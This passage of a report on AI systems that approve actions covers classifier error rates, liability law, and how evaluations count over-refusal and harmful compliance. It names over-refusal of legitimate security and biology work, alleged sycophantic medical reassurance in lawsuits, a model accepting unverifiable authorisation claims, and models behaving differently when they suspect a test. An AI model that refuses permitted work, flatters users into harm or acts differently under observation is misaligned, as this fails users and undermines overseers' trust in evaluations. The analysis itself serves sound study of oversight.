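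That last condition creates a problem that no interval accounts for. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be the hardest for a classifier to detect.

The low rate of false blocks can also be misleading, because harmless actions are much more common than dangerous ones. If one in every 1,000 actions that reach the classifier is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions it would block about eight dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, and let about two dangerous ones through. Five out of six blocks would be mistakes. That may still be an acceptable tradeoff, since a false block usually leads to one more attempt and a false approval might destroy a database.

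By the same arithmetic, and under that assumption, the second step spares users about 810 false blocks per 10,000 actions and lets through about one more dangerous action. The step is worth having unless a false approval does nearly 800 times as much harm as a false block. A false approval that deletes a scratch file obviously doesn't do that much harm, but one that affects a company's customer records may, which is a good reason to use stricter settings there.

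### Testing the software against people

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on how many dangerous commands people would miss. Anthropic ran a study in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

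Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests.

The gap is far too large to be chance, but the study favoured the software in some ways. The testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing to lose, and an engineer responsible for a live system would probably read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode has most trouble when permission is ambiguous. And the company that ran the study sells the product. The results are good evidence that auto mode beats approving commands out of habit, but much weaker evidence that it beats careful review, which Anthropic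 still recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another AI model graded the harm. Outside firms Anthropic hired to test auto mode reported encouraging results, though auto mode missed some attacks in one set of tests.

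On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Many users will therefore have an AI approver without choosing to.

Utah could also use the study's method to test its reviewers. Doctors there accepted 91% of the system's recommendations, but it's impossible to tell from that figure alone whether the system is good or the reviewers are tired. The state could add a few invented renewals that any attentive doctor should refuse, and count how many the reviewers catch.

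## Who is liable when an AI system says yes

Suppose an AI prescription renewal service like Utah's approves another 90 days of a blood pressure drug for a woman who has taken it for years. The drug becomes dangerous if her kidneys fail, because potassium then builds up in her blood. A hospital test two weeks earlier showed her kidneys were failing, but the service doesn't check hospital records. A month later her heart stops. She survives with brain damage, and her family wants somebody to pay for her care.

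Four parties had some part in the approval, and each can argue that it should not pay.

| Party | What it controlled | Its argument |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the AI model | The model's training and testing | It sold a general model and did not design the renewal service |
| Company that runs the service | The questions, the data sources and the rules for escalation | It relied on the model and on the patient's answers |
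| Supervising doctor | A monthly review of one renewal in 20 | This renewal was not in the sample |
| Patient | Her answers | Nobody had told her the test result |

To win a negligence claim, the family must prove that a defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her injury and losses. In a strict product liability claim, they must prove that the product was defective instead of proving carelessness.

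### What a missing record does to a claim

The family believes the service never asked about recent tests, and the company believes it did. An approval record would settle this quickly. Without one, neither side can prove its version, and the family loses because it has the burden of proof. The DEA, by contrast, treated unrecorded checks at Neumann's Pharmacy as checks that never happened, but an injured patient can't count on a court to do the same.

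The record can also help establish causation. Suppose 100 patients suffer this injury after the service skips a check, and the check would have saved 40 of them. If a court asks whether the check would more likely than not have saved a particular patient, and has only the 40% figure as evidence, all 100 lose and the company pays nothing. If the check would have saved 60, all 100 could win. A good record can replace that average with facts about one patient, for example by showing that the service escalated every request in which it detected a similar test result.

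### California rules out one defence

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, limits a defendant's ability to blame the AI system itself. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "used" extends the rule beyond developers to the company running the renewal service, and potentially to a doctor or hospital.

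No defendant was known to have won by blaming the AI system itself. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a bill analysis, cites a failed attempt by Air Canada. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

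Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The company in the example could still blame the developer or the doctor. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the model's mistake. That argument comes close to blaming the model, and courts will have to decide how much of it the law allows.

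Under AB 316, plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted, so a missing record hurts the family's case as much as it did before.

### The European duty to disclose evidence

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) addresses the problem of proof. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even when the manufacturer was not careless, and it covers products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 law. But the recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treat a substantial software update as a new release, so a major update could bring an older AI system under the new rules.

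Software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, counts as a product, and the recitals treat AI providers as manufacturers. Information is not a product, so a manufacturer might argue that a chatbot's bad advice is only information. That argument would be harder to make about software that renews a prescription.

Under the directive, anyone who suffers a covered injury can claim compensation, even if they never used the product. This right is broader than the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act, which belongs only to the person subject to a decision. But the directive does not cover several kinds of harmful approval.

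| Approval by a defective AI system | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| It renews a drug that injures the patient | Yes |
| It grants a loan the borrower can't repay | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| It lets a coding agent delete a company's customer records | No, because these are business data |
| It lets a coding agent delete someone's family photographs | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |

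People with uncovered losses may still have claims under other laws.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, a court must consider whether it failed to do so. An AI system that screens out unsafe renewals seems similar. But a mistaken approval doesn't necessarily prove a defect, since the public may not be entitled to expect a perfect record from software any more than from doctors.

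If the renewal service operated in the EU, the family could sue the company that built it, and the model's developer if the model was a defective component. Neither could reduce what it owed by showing that the doctor should have caught the error, and neither could rely on a contract term that excluded liability. A court could reduce the payment if the patient was at fault. The directive would not make the doctor liable, so a claim against her would depend on national law.

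The family would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive gives it help with evidence:

1. The family presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the renewal, the hospital test and a medical opinion.
2. At the family's request, the court requires the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present technical material in a form the family can understand.
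3. If the company fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. Once the defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the injury if injuries of that kind typically result from such a defect.

The company can rebut both presumptions. To rebut the presumption of defect, it would probably need the records it had failed to produce.

These rules have a gap. The disclosure duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that hides its logs risks the presumption, while one that never kept any can say it has nothing to disclose. The recitals close part of the gap by treating a product as presumptively defective if it lacks a logging function that the law requires. This doesn't clearly cover cases where the product can keep logs but the business using it has switched logging off.

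If the family sues only the developer, the company running the service may hold the crucial records, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. But the court must presume the defect or the causal link if the family shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Under the recitals, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to qualify for this presumption.

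A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Developers of AI models may well rely on it, since they can't fully explain how their models reach decisions. But a company would struggle to show that a mistake was undiscoverable if testing its system on a few hundred invented renewals could have revealed it.

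### Who bears the risk in American health care

In the United States, hospitals and AI companies are arguing about liability before many cases have reached court. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) reported that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI developers over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Anderson said that in most states, the health care provider is liable if something goes wrong while it is using an AI tool. Hospitals worry about agents whose decisions clinicians can't explain, and about agents that might leave protected systems and expose patients' records.

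The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, argues that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm, not automatically on the doctor. Its members would benefit from this rule, but the argument is sound in the kidney example. The supervising doctor could not have prevented an approval she never saw, while the company could have made the service request recent test results. The rule is harder to apply when knowledge is divided, for example if only the developer knows that the model tends to overlook kidney problems and only the company knows which patients have them.

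Anderson also said that Utah was considering shared liability and Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance. He took this as a sign that more technology companies may accept part of the risk. Insurance gives an injured patient a better chance of being paid if the policy covers the injury, but it doesn't settle who was at fault. Utah's waiver of some professional rules doesn't settle that either, because licensing and compensation are separate matters. An insurer would have reason to ask what the system checks and records, because it would pay for the mistakes.

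### Suits over chatbots that agreed too readily

The largest group of American lawsuits concerns chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is safe to stop taking a drug or stay at home may treat the answer as permission, even though the chatbot is not strictly an approver, because users can act without its permission.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their central allegation, that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it. They allege that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Florida had made similar allegations in June, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

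OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports that OpenAI wants policies that cover the whole industry, not one company. The eight states are suing under consumer protection laws, which ban deceptive business practices, so they can focus on what OpenAI told the public about safety. Their cases may therefore depend less on proving that a particular answer caused a particular injury.

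Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, advised him to rest in a recliner and treated his dizzy spells as not yet serious. In July 2025 he asked about tenderness in his groin and whether to go to hospital, and the chatbot allegedly assured him that the tenderness was "not something dangerous". Hours later he nearly died from blood clots in his lungs, which his doctors said his immobility had probably caused. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

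Winters has better evidence than most people harmed by an approval, because he can quote the messages. But he must show that different answers would have changed what he did. His complaint says relatives urged him to seek care and doctors had dismissed his symptoms for years, so OpenAI could argue that he would have stayed at home anyway. He can reply that he asked the chatbot about going to hospital that day, which suggests he would have followed its advice.

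He also relies on a California rule that presumes negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. He cites two laws. One bans practising medicine without a licence, and the court would have to decide whether a chatbot's maker can break it. The other bars AI systems from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. That part of the claim looks weak because, according to the complaint itself, the law took effect around 1 January 2026, more than five months after his injury.

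Other suits involve something closer to a harmful approval. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports parents' allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died at 19, allege that ChatGPT recommended drugs and doses to him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. OpenAI replied that Nelson had used an older version that is no longer available, according to Particle.news' *Family Sues OpenAI Over Teen’s Overdose, Seeks to Halt ChatGPT Health*.

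The alleged victim may be someone other than the user. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit in which a plaintiff identified as Doe alleges that ChatGPT worsened another person's delusions and helped him plan violence. Alleged victims like Doe may have no access to the conversation and would need a court order to get it.

### Whom the lawsuits leave out

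These cases can't show how often chatbots give harmful answers, because people don't sue over dangerous answers they ignored. The plaintiffs are people who suffered severe injuries, or their families, who connected the injury to a chatbot and found a lawyer.

They show even less about harmful refusals. Suppose a man with chest pain asks a chatbot about his symptoms, it refuses to discuss medical matters, and he goes to bed. If he dies, his family may never learn that he asked. If they do, they would have to show that the company owed him an answer and that a good one would have saved him. Patients do sue health insurers over refusals, as in the case against UnitedHealthcare, but an insurer has promised to pay for care, while an AI company usually hasn't promised to answer every question.

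A company that learned only from its lawsuits would therefore refuse too much. Winters asks the court to make ChatGPT refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, with no way for users to get around the refusal. According to his complaint, OpenAI itself reports that more than 230 million people seek medical advice from ChatGPT each week. If bad answers seriously harmed one in a million of them, that would be 230 people a week. But if two in a million got urgent care because of a good answer, refusing everyone would do more harm. Nobody has measured either rate, and the lawsuits provide no evidence about the second.

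### Paying for harm or requiring checks

Companies that are liable for outcomes can choose the cheapest checks that work and replace them when better ones appear. A regulator's list of required steps can become outdated, and a company can complete it as mechanically as the Lightcap checker completed its assessments.

Process duties can catch carelessness before anyone is hurt. Under liability based only on outcomes, the lender Money3 would have paid nothing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis defends liability as a motive for care, but it also quotes Paul Scharre of the Center for New American Security, who warned that waiting for concrete harm before regulating the most advanced AI would almost certainly be too late.

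Outcome liability also fails when a company can't pay. If a company with $5 million in assets approves something that does $500 million of damage, others bear at least 99% of the loss unless the company is insured. This weakens its incentive to be careful. The case for process duties is stronger for such companies, and also for arms exports, where victims can seldom trace their injuries to an approval. Outcome liability suits prescription renewals better, because the patient can identify the approval and an insurer can cover the loss.

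The law can combine safety rules with liability. In California, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence, and under the EU's Product Liability Directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption that the product was defective. These presumptions give companies a reason to make the required checks even if inspectors rarely visit, but only if injured people sue.

A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed that courts presume a company was not liable for harm caused by its AI system if a private body designated by the state's attorney general had certified the system. The claimant would have to prove otherwise. The presumption would reward companies for accepting outside checks. But if the certifier looked only at written procedures, an injured patient could find it harder to win a case against a company whose system had never been tested on whether it would refuse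 a dangerous request.

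## Whether AI evaluations undercount harmful compliance

AI companies test whether their models refuse dangerous requests, and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. They also test whether models refuse harmless requests. A model over-complies when it goes along with a request it should refuse, question or pass to a person, and over-refuses when it refuses a request it should grant. If the tests miss more over-compliance than over-refusal, companies that tune their models to score well will make them too quick to approve requests.

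### How evaluators score the two errors

An evaluator starts with two sets of prompts. One contains requests a model should refuse, such as help with fraud or a weapon. The other contains requests that sound alarming but are harmless, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) label each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, and then calculate two rates:

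over-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused ÷ all harmless prompts

harmful compliance rate = harmful prompts given an unsafe answer ÷ all harmful prompts

If a model refuses 8 of 200 harmless prompts and gives unsafe answers to 6 of 150 harmful ones, both rates are 4%. An answer that corrects a harmful prompt's premise counts as safe.

The best-known public tests date from 2024. HarmBench measures whether a model produces harmful content, often under automated attack, and doesn't penalise it for refusing harmless requests. XSTest added 250 harmless prompts that share words with harmful ones, and OR-Bench expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that OR-Bench ranked 32 models and found a correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal, meaning that the models that were best at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless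 ones most often.

Al Hasan and Biswas measured both errors in 21 models that anyone can download. These are some of their results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Across all the models, the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of complying with harmful ones had a correlation of −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas concluded that a model's refusal rate is essentially no guide to how it handles harmful requests. But that result depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, the published rates have a correlation of about −0.38, so models that refused more harmless requests did tend to comply with fewer harmful ones. A model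 can still do well on both measures, as Qwen-2.5-7B did.

Evaluators also measure harmful compliance less reliably than over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas had two AI models judge the answers. The judges' estimates had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal rates but only 0.36 for harmful compliance rates. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about answers that gave partial help or added a disclaimer.

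One of the researchers then inspected 50 disagreements and reported siding with the first judge in 47 cases and the second in 41. The two figures can't both be right if the judges really disagreed in all 50, because a person can't agree with two different labels for the same answer.

The samples are lopsided too. The margins of error imply that the audit used about 80,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts but only about 650 harmful ones. Airavata's over-refusal rate has a margin of about a third of a percentage point, and its harmful compliance rate one of about two and a half points. (The samples behind Claude Code's auto mode were uneven in the same way.)

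### When a refusal defends a bad rule

All these tests depend on somebody deciding which requests a model should refuse. Pattison and colleagues examined requests that standard tests would probably misclassify. They used an AI model to write 1,290 requests for help getting round rules, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. Some requests involved fair rules and served as a control. In the rest, the rule was unjust, the body imposing it had no authority, officials applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason to break it.

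Pattison and colleagues examined 19,430 answers from 18 model configurations to requests with a good case for breaking the rule, and counted 75.4% as refusals. The refusal rate was still 59.6% for requests that needed no dangerous knowledge. In more than half of the refusals, the model considered whether the rule should be obeyed and then declined to help anyway. Models helped only 4.2% of the time when the rule was fair, so they did distinguish between good and bad rules to some extent.

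The 75.4% includes answers that offered sympathy, general information or a legal route, because the test counted an answer as help only if it explained how to break the rule. A tenant whom a model directs to a housing tribunal, for example, gets some help, though not the help he asked for.

The study also treated the user's story as true. A model in real use can't verify a tenant's account of the landlord's policy, and one that accepted every such story would be easy to fool. Grok 4 helped users break bad rules more often than any other model tested, at 58.0%, but it also helped them break a third of the fair ones.

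### What recent system cards report

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives both error rates for several models. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran them once with no added instructions, as a software developer might, and once with the instructions it uses on its consumer site, claude.ai.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, mainly reports "safe completion", the share of cases in which the model's answer and actions stay within policy. It presents over-refusal in a chart that combines safety on harmful requests with helpfulness on legitimate ones. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

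| Model and test | Harmful requests it helped with or did not refuse | Harmless requests it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, no added instructions | 5.33% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5, no added instructions | 3.66% | 0.09% |
| Claude Opus 5, claude.ai | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no added instructions | 3.33% | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, claude.ai | 0.80% | 1.54% |
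| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity jailbreaks | 8.5% | Fewer than GPT-5.6 (different test) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cybersecurity jailbreaks | 41% | More than GPT-6 Astra (different test) |

OpenAI's figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI's come from deliberate attacks and Anthropic's come from plain requests. OpenAI also builds its main safety tests from cases its earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

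In the Claude figures, the instructions used on claude.ai led Fable 5.1 to help with about 49 fewer of every 1,000 harmful requests and refuse about 3 more of every 1,000 harmless ones. But harmless requests are far more common. If they outnumber harmful ones by 100 to 1, the instructions cause about seven false refusals for each false approval they prevent, so using the instructions is worthwhile only if a false approval does at least seven times as much harm as a false refusal.

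Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November, but the September card still shows how the company measures each error.

### Reasons to think harmful compliance is undercounted

Suppose a lender asks a model to decide on the loan from the opening example, where the payslip contradicts the stated income. The request is polite, lawful and routine, so an evaluator would class it as a harmless prompt, for which the only recordable error is a refusal. Approving the loan without reading the payslip would count as a success. A model that complied with every request would have a perfect over-refusal score, and only its answers to openly harmful prompts would count against it.

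Newer tests include harm that is harder to spot. In Anthropic's test on covert influence campaigns, a simulated user asks for help with ordinary tasks, such as debugging code or sorting posts, and gradually reveals a deceptive aim. OpenAI tests conversations about violence and self-harm in which no single message reveals the danger. But these tests mostly measure whether a model can recognise a dangerous situation or a dishonest user. A loan applicant may have typed the wrong figure by mistake, and the model then needs to notice that the evidence doesn't support approval.

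Anthropic's reviewers noted that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended. In a separate audit, it was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. An approver that takes "my manager has agreed to this" at face value can do a lot of damage without receiving an openly harmful request.

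The harmful compliance rate also weights all failures equally, so an insulting joke counts as much as working instructions for a weapon. An average can hide who is harmed. In a test of hateful prompts, Airavata gave unsafe answers to 4.2% of harmful prompts overall but to 9% of those about people with mental disabilities.

No one follows up on what an answer led to, either. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's mental health tests check only whether an answer broke the company's policy, when what matters is whether it helped or harmed the user. Harm to other people is even harder to see. The grader of an approved loan or a filled prescription sees a few lines of text and can't tell whether a family later went short of food or a teenager found the pills.

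Companies usually report agreeable but wrong answers separately from refusal test results. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5, for example, covers sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in its assessment of the model's general behaviour. Yet the reassurance about blood clots that Scott Winters alleges in his lawsuit would in effect be a harmful approval, even if it were labelled sycophancy.

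Finally, a model may behave better when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the evidence suggested that the model thought it was being tested and let this shape a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Suspecting a test could distort either error rate, but a blunt request for a bomb recipe is probably easier to recognise as a test than a routine question, so the measured rate of harmful compliance would be distorted more.

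### Reasons to think over-refusal is undercounted instead

Safety testing began with harmful compliance and still focuses mostly on it. Campbell (2026) writes in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* that most safety benchmarks treat any refusal as a success. In its September card, Anthropic tests Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 for help with malicious coding, misuse of computers, influence campaigns, self-harm and several other dangers. It measures over-refusal mainly with sets of single harmless prompts.

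Test prompts can miss most of the refusals that customers experience. Anthropic's card gives Claude Fable 5 an over-refusal rate of 0.01% with no added instructions and 0.59% on claude.ai. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused about 35% of the long, difficult tasks in a test run by outside evaluators. Another tester reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

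The tasks were harder and more technical than Anthropic's prompts, which explains part of the gap. But Anthropic also ran its tests without the classifiers that screen requests in the finished product. This omission makes the published figures understate over-refusal, since they don't count harmless requests that a classifier would block, such as a question about enzymes. It also makes them overstate harmful compliance, since the classifiers would stop some dangerous requests that the model would answer.

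Some of these blocks are milder than they sound. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's explanation that requests flagged by the classifiers go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that more than 95% of sessions involve no such switch. An answer from a weaker model is usually better than none. Still, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. If Anthropic could safely remove that many blocks, it was probably turning away many legitimate researchers.

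Campbell's evidence comes from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students made 2,390 requests to AI models, all for legitimate defence, and the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests to make systems harder to attack, 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, and no requests to read logs. Words such as "exploit" and "payload" made a refusal 2.72 times as likely.

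Telling the model that the work was authorised seemed to make it refuse more often. When Campbell and colleagues removed such statements from a set of prompts, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A defender who gets no help may lose a server, and the owner will blame the attacker. But the data contain no requests from attackers, so they can't show how many attackers a more permissive model would have helped.

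Overly cautious answers can also harm patients, even when the AI does not refuse to help. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that cautious health advice can feed anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder by encouraging people to keep checking for symptoms or to see doctors needlessly. An evaluator would label such an answer safe compliance, so neither error rate would include the harm. Their evidence is thin, because they put only 21 questions to three chatbots, one of the researchers labelled the answers, and a second person who relabelled a sample agreed only moderately. Still, it would be odd to accept that an answer can injure someone by reassuring them but not by frightening them.

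Evaluators may overcount harmful compliance. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately conservative. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for a drug injection but described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's test flagged many such answers for their practical detail, although many of them discouraged drug use. A health worker who gives clean needles to drug users might well consider some of these answers correct.

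Other tests do penalise a model for complying too readily. Anthropic's test of factual knowledge counts wrong answers as well as right ones in its score. Mythos 5.1 answered more often than Mythos 5, got more questions right and more wrong, and scored slightly lower. OpenAI tests whether agents carry out unauthorised transactions or destroy data, and has replayed more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks to look for misconduct.

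The claim that evaluations undercount harmful compliance is weak for openly malicious requests, because companies test these heavily, grade them strictly and leave out safeguards that would improve the results. It is more plausible for ordinary requests backed by poor evidence, which are what most approvers deal with. But evaluations also do a poor job of measuring refusals of ordinary requests backed by good evidence, so nobody can yet tell whether the published scores more often miss harmful approvals or mistaken refusals.

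### Two models with the same score

Even if every error is counted correctly, an average error rate could mislead a company choosing between two models. Suppose Model A refuses 19% of harmless requests and approves 1% of harmful ones, while Model B refuses 1% of harmless requests and approves 19% of harmful ones. Each has an average error rate of 10%, so a ranking based on that average would rate them equally.

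Let N be the number of harmless requests and M the number of harmful ones. Let B be the loss from a false refusal and H the harm from a false approval, as before. A model with over-refusal rate r and harmful compliance rate c then has an expected loss of

rNB + cMH.

Take a workplace that receives 10,000 harmless requests and 700 harmful ones, with B = 1 and H = 300.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
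| False refusals | 1,900 | 100 |
| False approvals | 7 | 133 |
| Loss from false refusals | 1,900 | 100 |
| Loss from false approvals | 2,100 | 39,900 |
| Total expected loss | 4,000 | 40,000 |

Model B does ten times as much harm. But in a workplace that also receives 10,000 harmless requests but only 100 harmful ones, with H = 5, Model A's expected loss is 1,905 and Model B's is 195, so Model A is almost ten times worse. Their expected losses are equal only when MH = NB, meaning that approving every harmful request would do as much damage as refusing every harmless one.

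Weighting by severity therefore doesn't always favour the stricter model. A company needs values of M and H for its own work, which a benchmark can't provide. The company also needs error rates for each level of severity, because a model that fails on 1% of harmful requests could be failing on the most dangerous ones.

### Testing with matched pairs

A fairer comparison would give a model pairs of requests that differ only in whether the evidence is good enough. In one version of the loan application, the payslip confirms the $4,000 a month that the applicant claims, and in the other it shows $1,900. For a coding agent deciding whether to delete a shared branch of code, the user might name that branch in one version and only ask for a tidy-up in the other. For a security team, one version could include a signed authorisation that the model can check, and the other only a claim to have one.

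The model answers each version in a separate session and can approve the request, refuse it, or hold it and list what is missing. Each pair has four possible results.

| Evidence is sufficient | Evidence is insufficient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Holds or refuses | Right both times |
| Approves | Approves | Over-compliance |
| Holds or refuses | Holds or refuses | Over-refusal |
| Holds or refuses | Approves | Wrong both times |

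In a paired test, a model that approves every request or refuses every request gets half its answers right but no complete pair. The test also uses equal numbers of harmful and legitimate prompts with the same vocabulary, so neither a shortage of harmful prompts nor a word such as "exploit" can skew the result. Evaluators should record holds separately from refusals, because a request for a missing document usually burdens the user much less than an outright refusal.

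The pairs should start from real requests of the kind the model will handle. The evaluators would weaken good evidence in half of the pairs and repair bad evidence in the other half, because a model could learn to spot the editing if they only weakened evidence. Specialists who haven't seen the model's answers would decide whether each file is sufficient, and the evaluators would drop any pair the specialists disagree on.

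Half the questions should ask whether to grant the request and half whether to stop it, since some models tend to answer "no" to either question. Evaluators should also test the complete product, including its classifiers, at the settings customers will use. OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most use is at that setting, but a company might well choose a higher one for an agent that approves payments.

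About 1,000 pairs would be enough for a useful test. If a model approved both versions in 12% of pairs and rejected both in 8%, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The evaluators would then compare these results with the model's scores on standard tests. Suppose the standard tests show 5% harmful compliance and 1% over-refusal. If the pairs show 20% and 6%, harmful compliance is 15 points higher than on the standard tests and over-refusal only five points higher, which would support the claim that standard tests undercount harmful compliance. If the pairs show 8% and 16%, the standard tests have missed more over-refusal than harmful compliance. A result from one model would not be conclusive, but the same pattern across several companies' models and several kinds of approval would be strong evidence.

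To turn those rates into expected harm, the specialists would estimate the loss from each error, including losses to people outside the conversation, before seeing any answers. They would also need to know how often requests arrive with insufficient evidence, so they would read the files for a random sample of real requests, both approved and refused.

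## What an AI agent should record when it approves

A reviewer can judge an approval only by the records the approver kept. Most AI agents keep a log, a list of events that their software writes as it runs. An entry such as "approved, 15:40" shows only that the software wrote those words, not that a person approved anything or that the log contains every action the agent took. A log becomes evidence when somebody who wasn't there can use it to check a particular claim and has good reason to trust whoever wrote the log.

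*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) explains what each of several standard tools for protecting logs can prove. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if anyone edits the file. It can show that a record hasn't changed since someone stored the hash, but not that the record was ever true. A digital signature shows which key signed a record, but not that the key's owner had authority to approve. A recorded approval shows what somebody decided, but not whether that person understood the consequences.

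Good evidence is only one part of accountability. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about AI agents, most of them research papers. In 37, they could clearly see how a system traced its actions. They could see where a person or a rule could stop an action in only six, whether someone independent checked the result in four, and how an affected person could challenge it in one. Some of these systems may have controls that the public documents don't mention. But if an agent cancels a traveller's booking by mistake, a perfect trace on the company's server won't help him much unless he can dispute the cancellation.

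### Turning a promise into a claim that records can settle

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, begins with a firm that says of its AI agent, "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this as it stands, because it gives no period and doesn't define approval. Before anyone reads a record, the firm and the auditor have to settle four things:

- the policy and its version
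- the actions and the period that the claim covers
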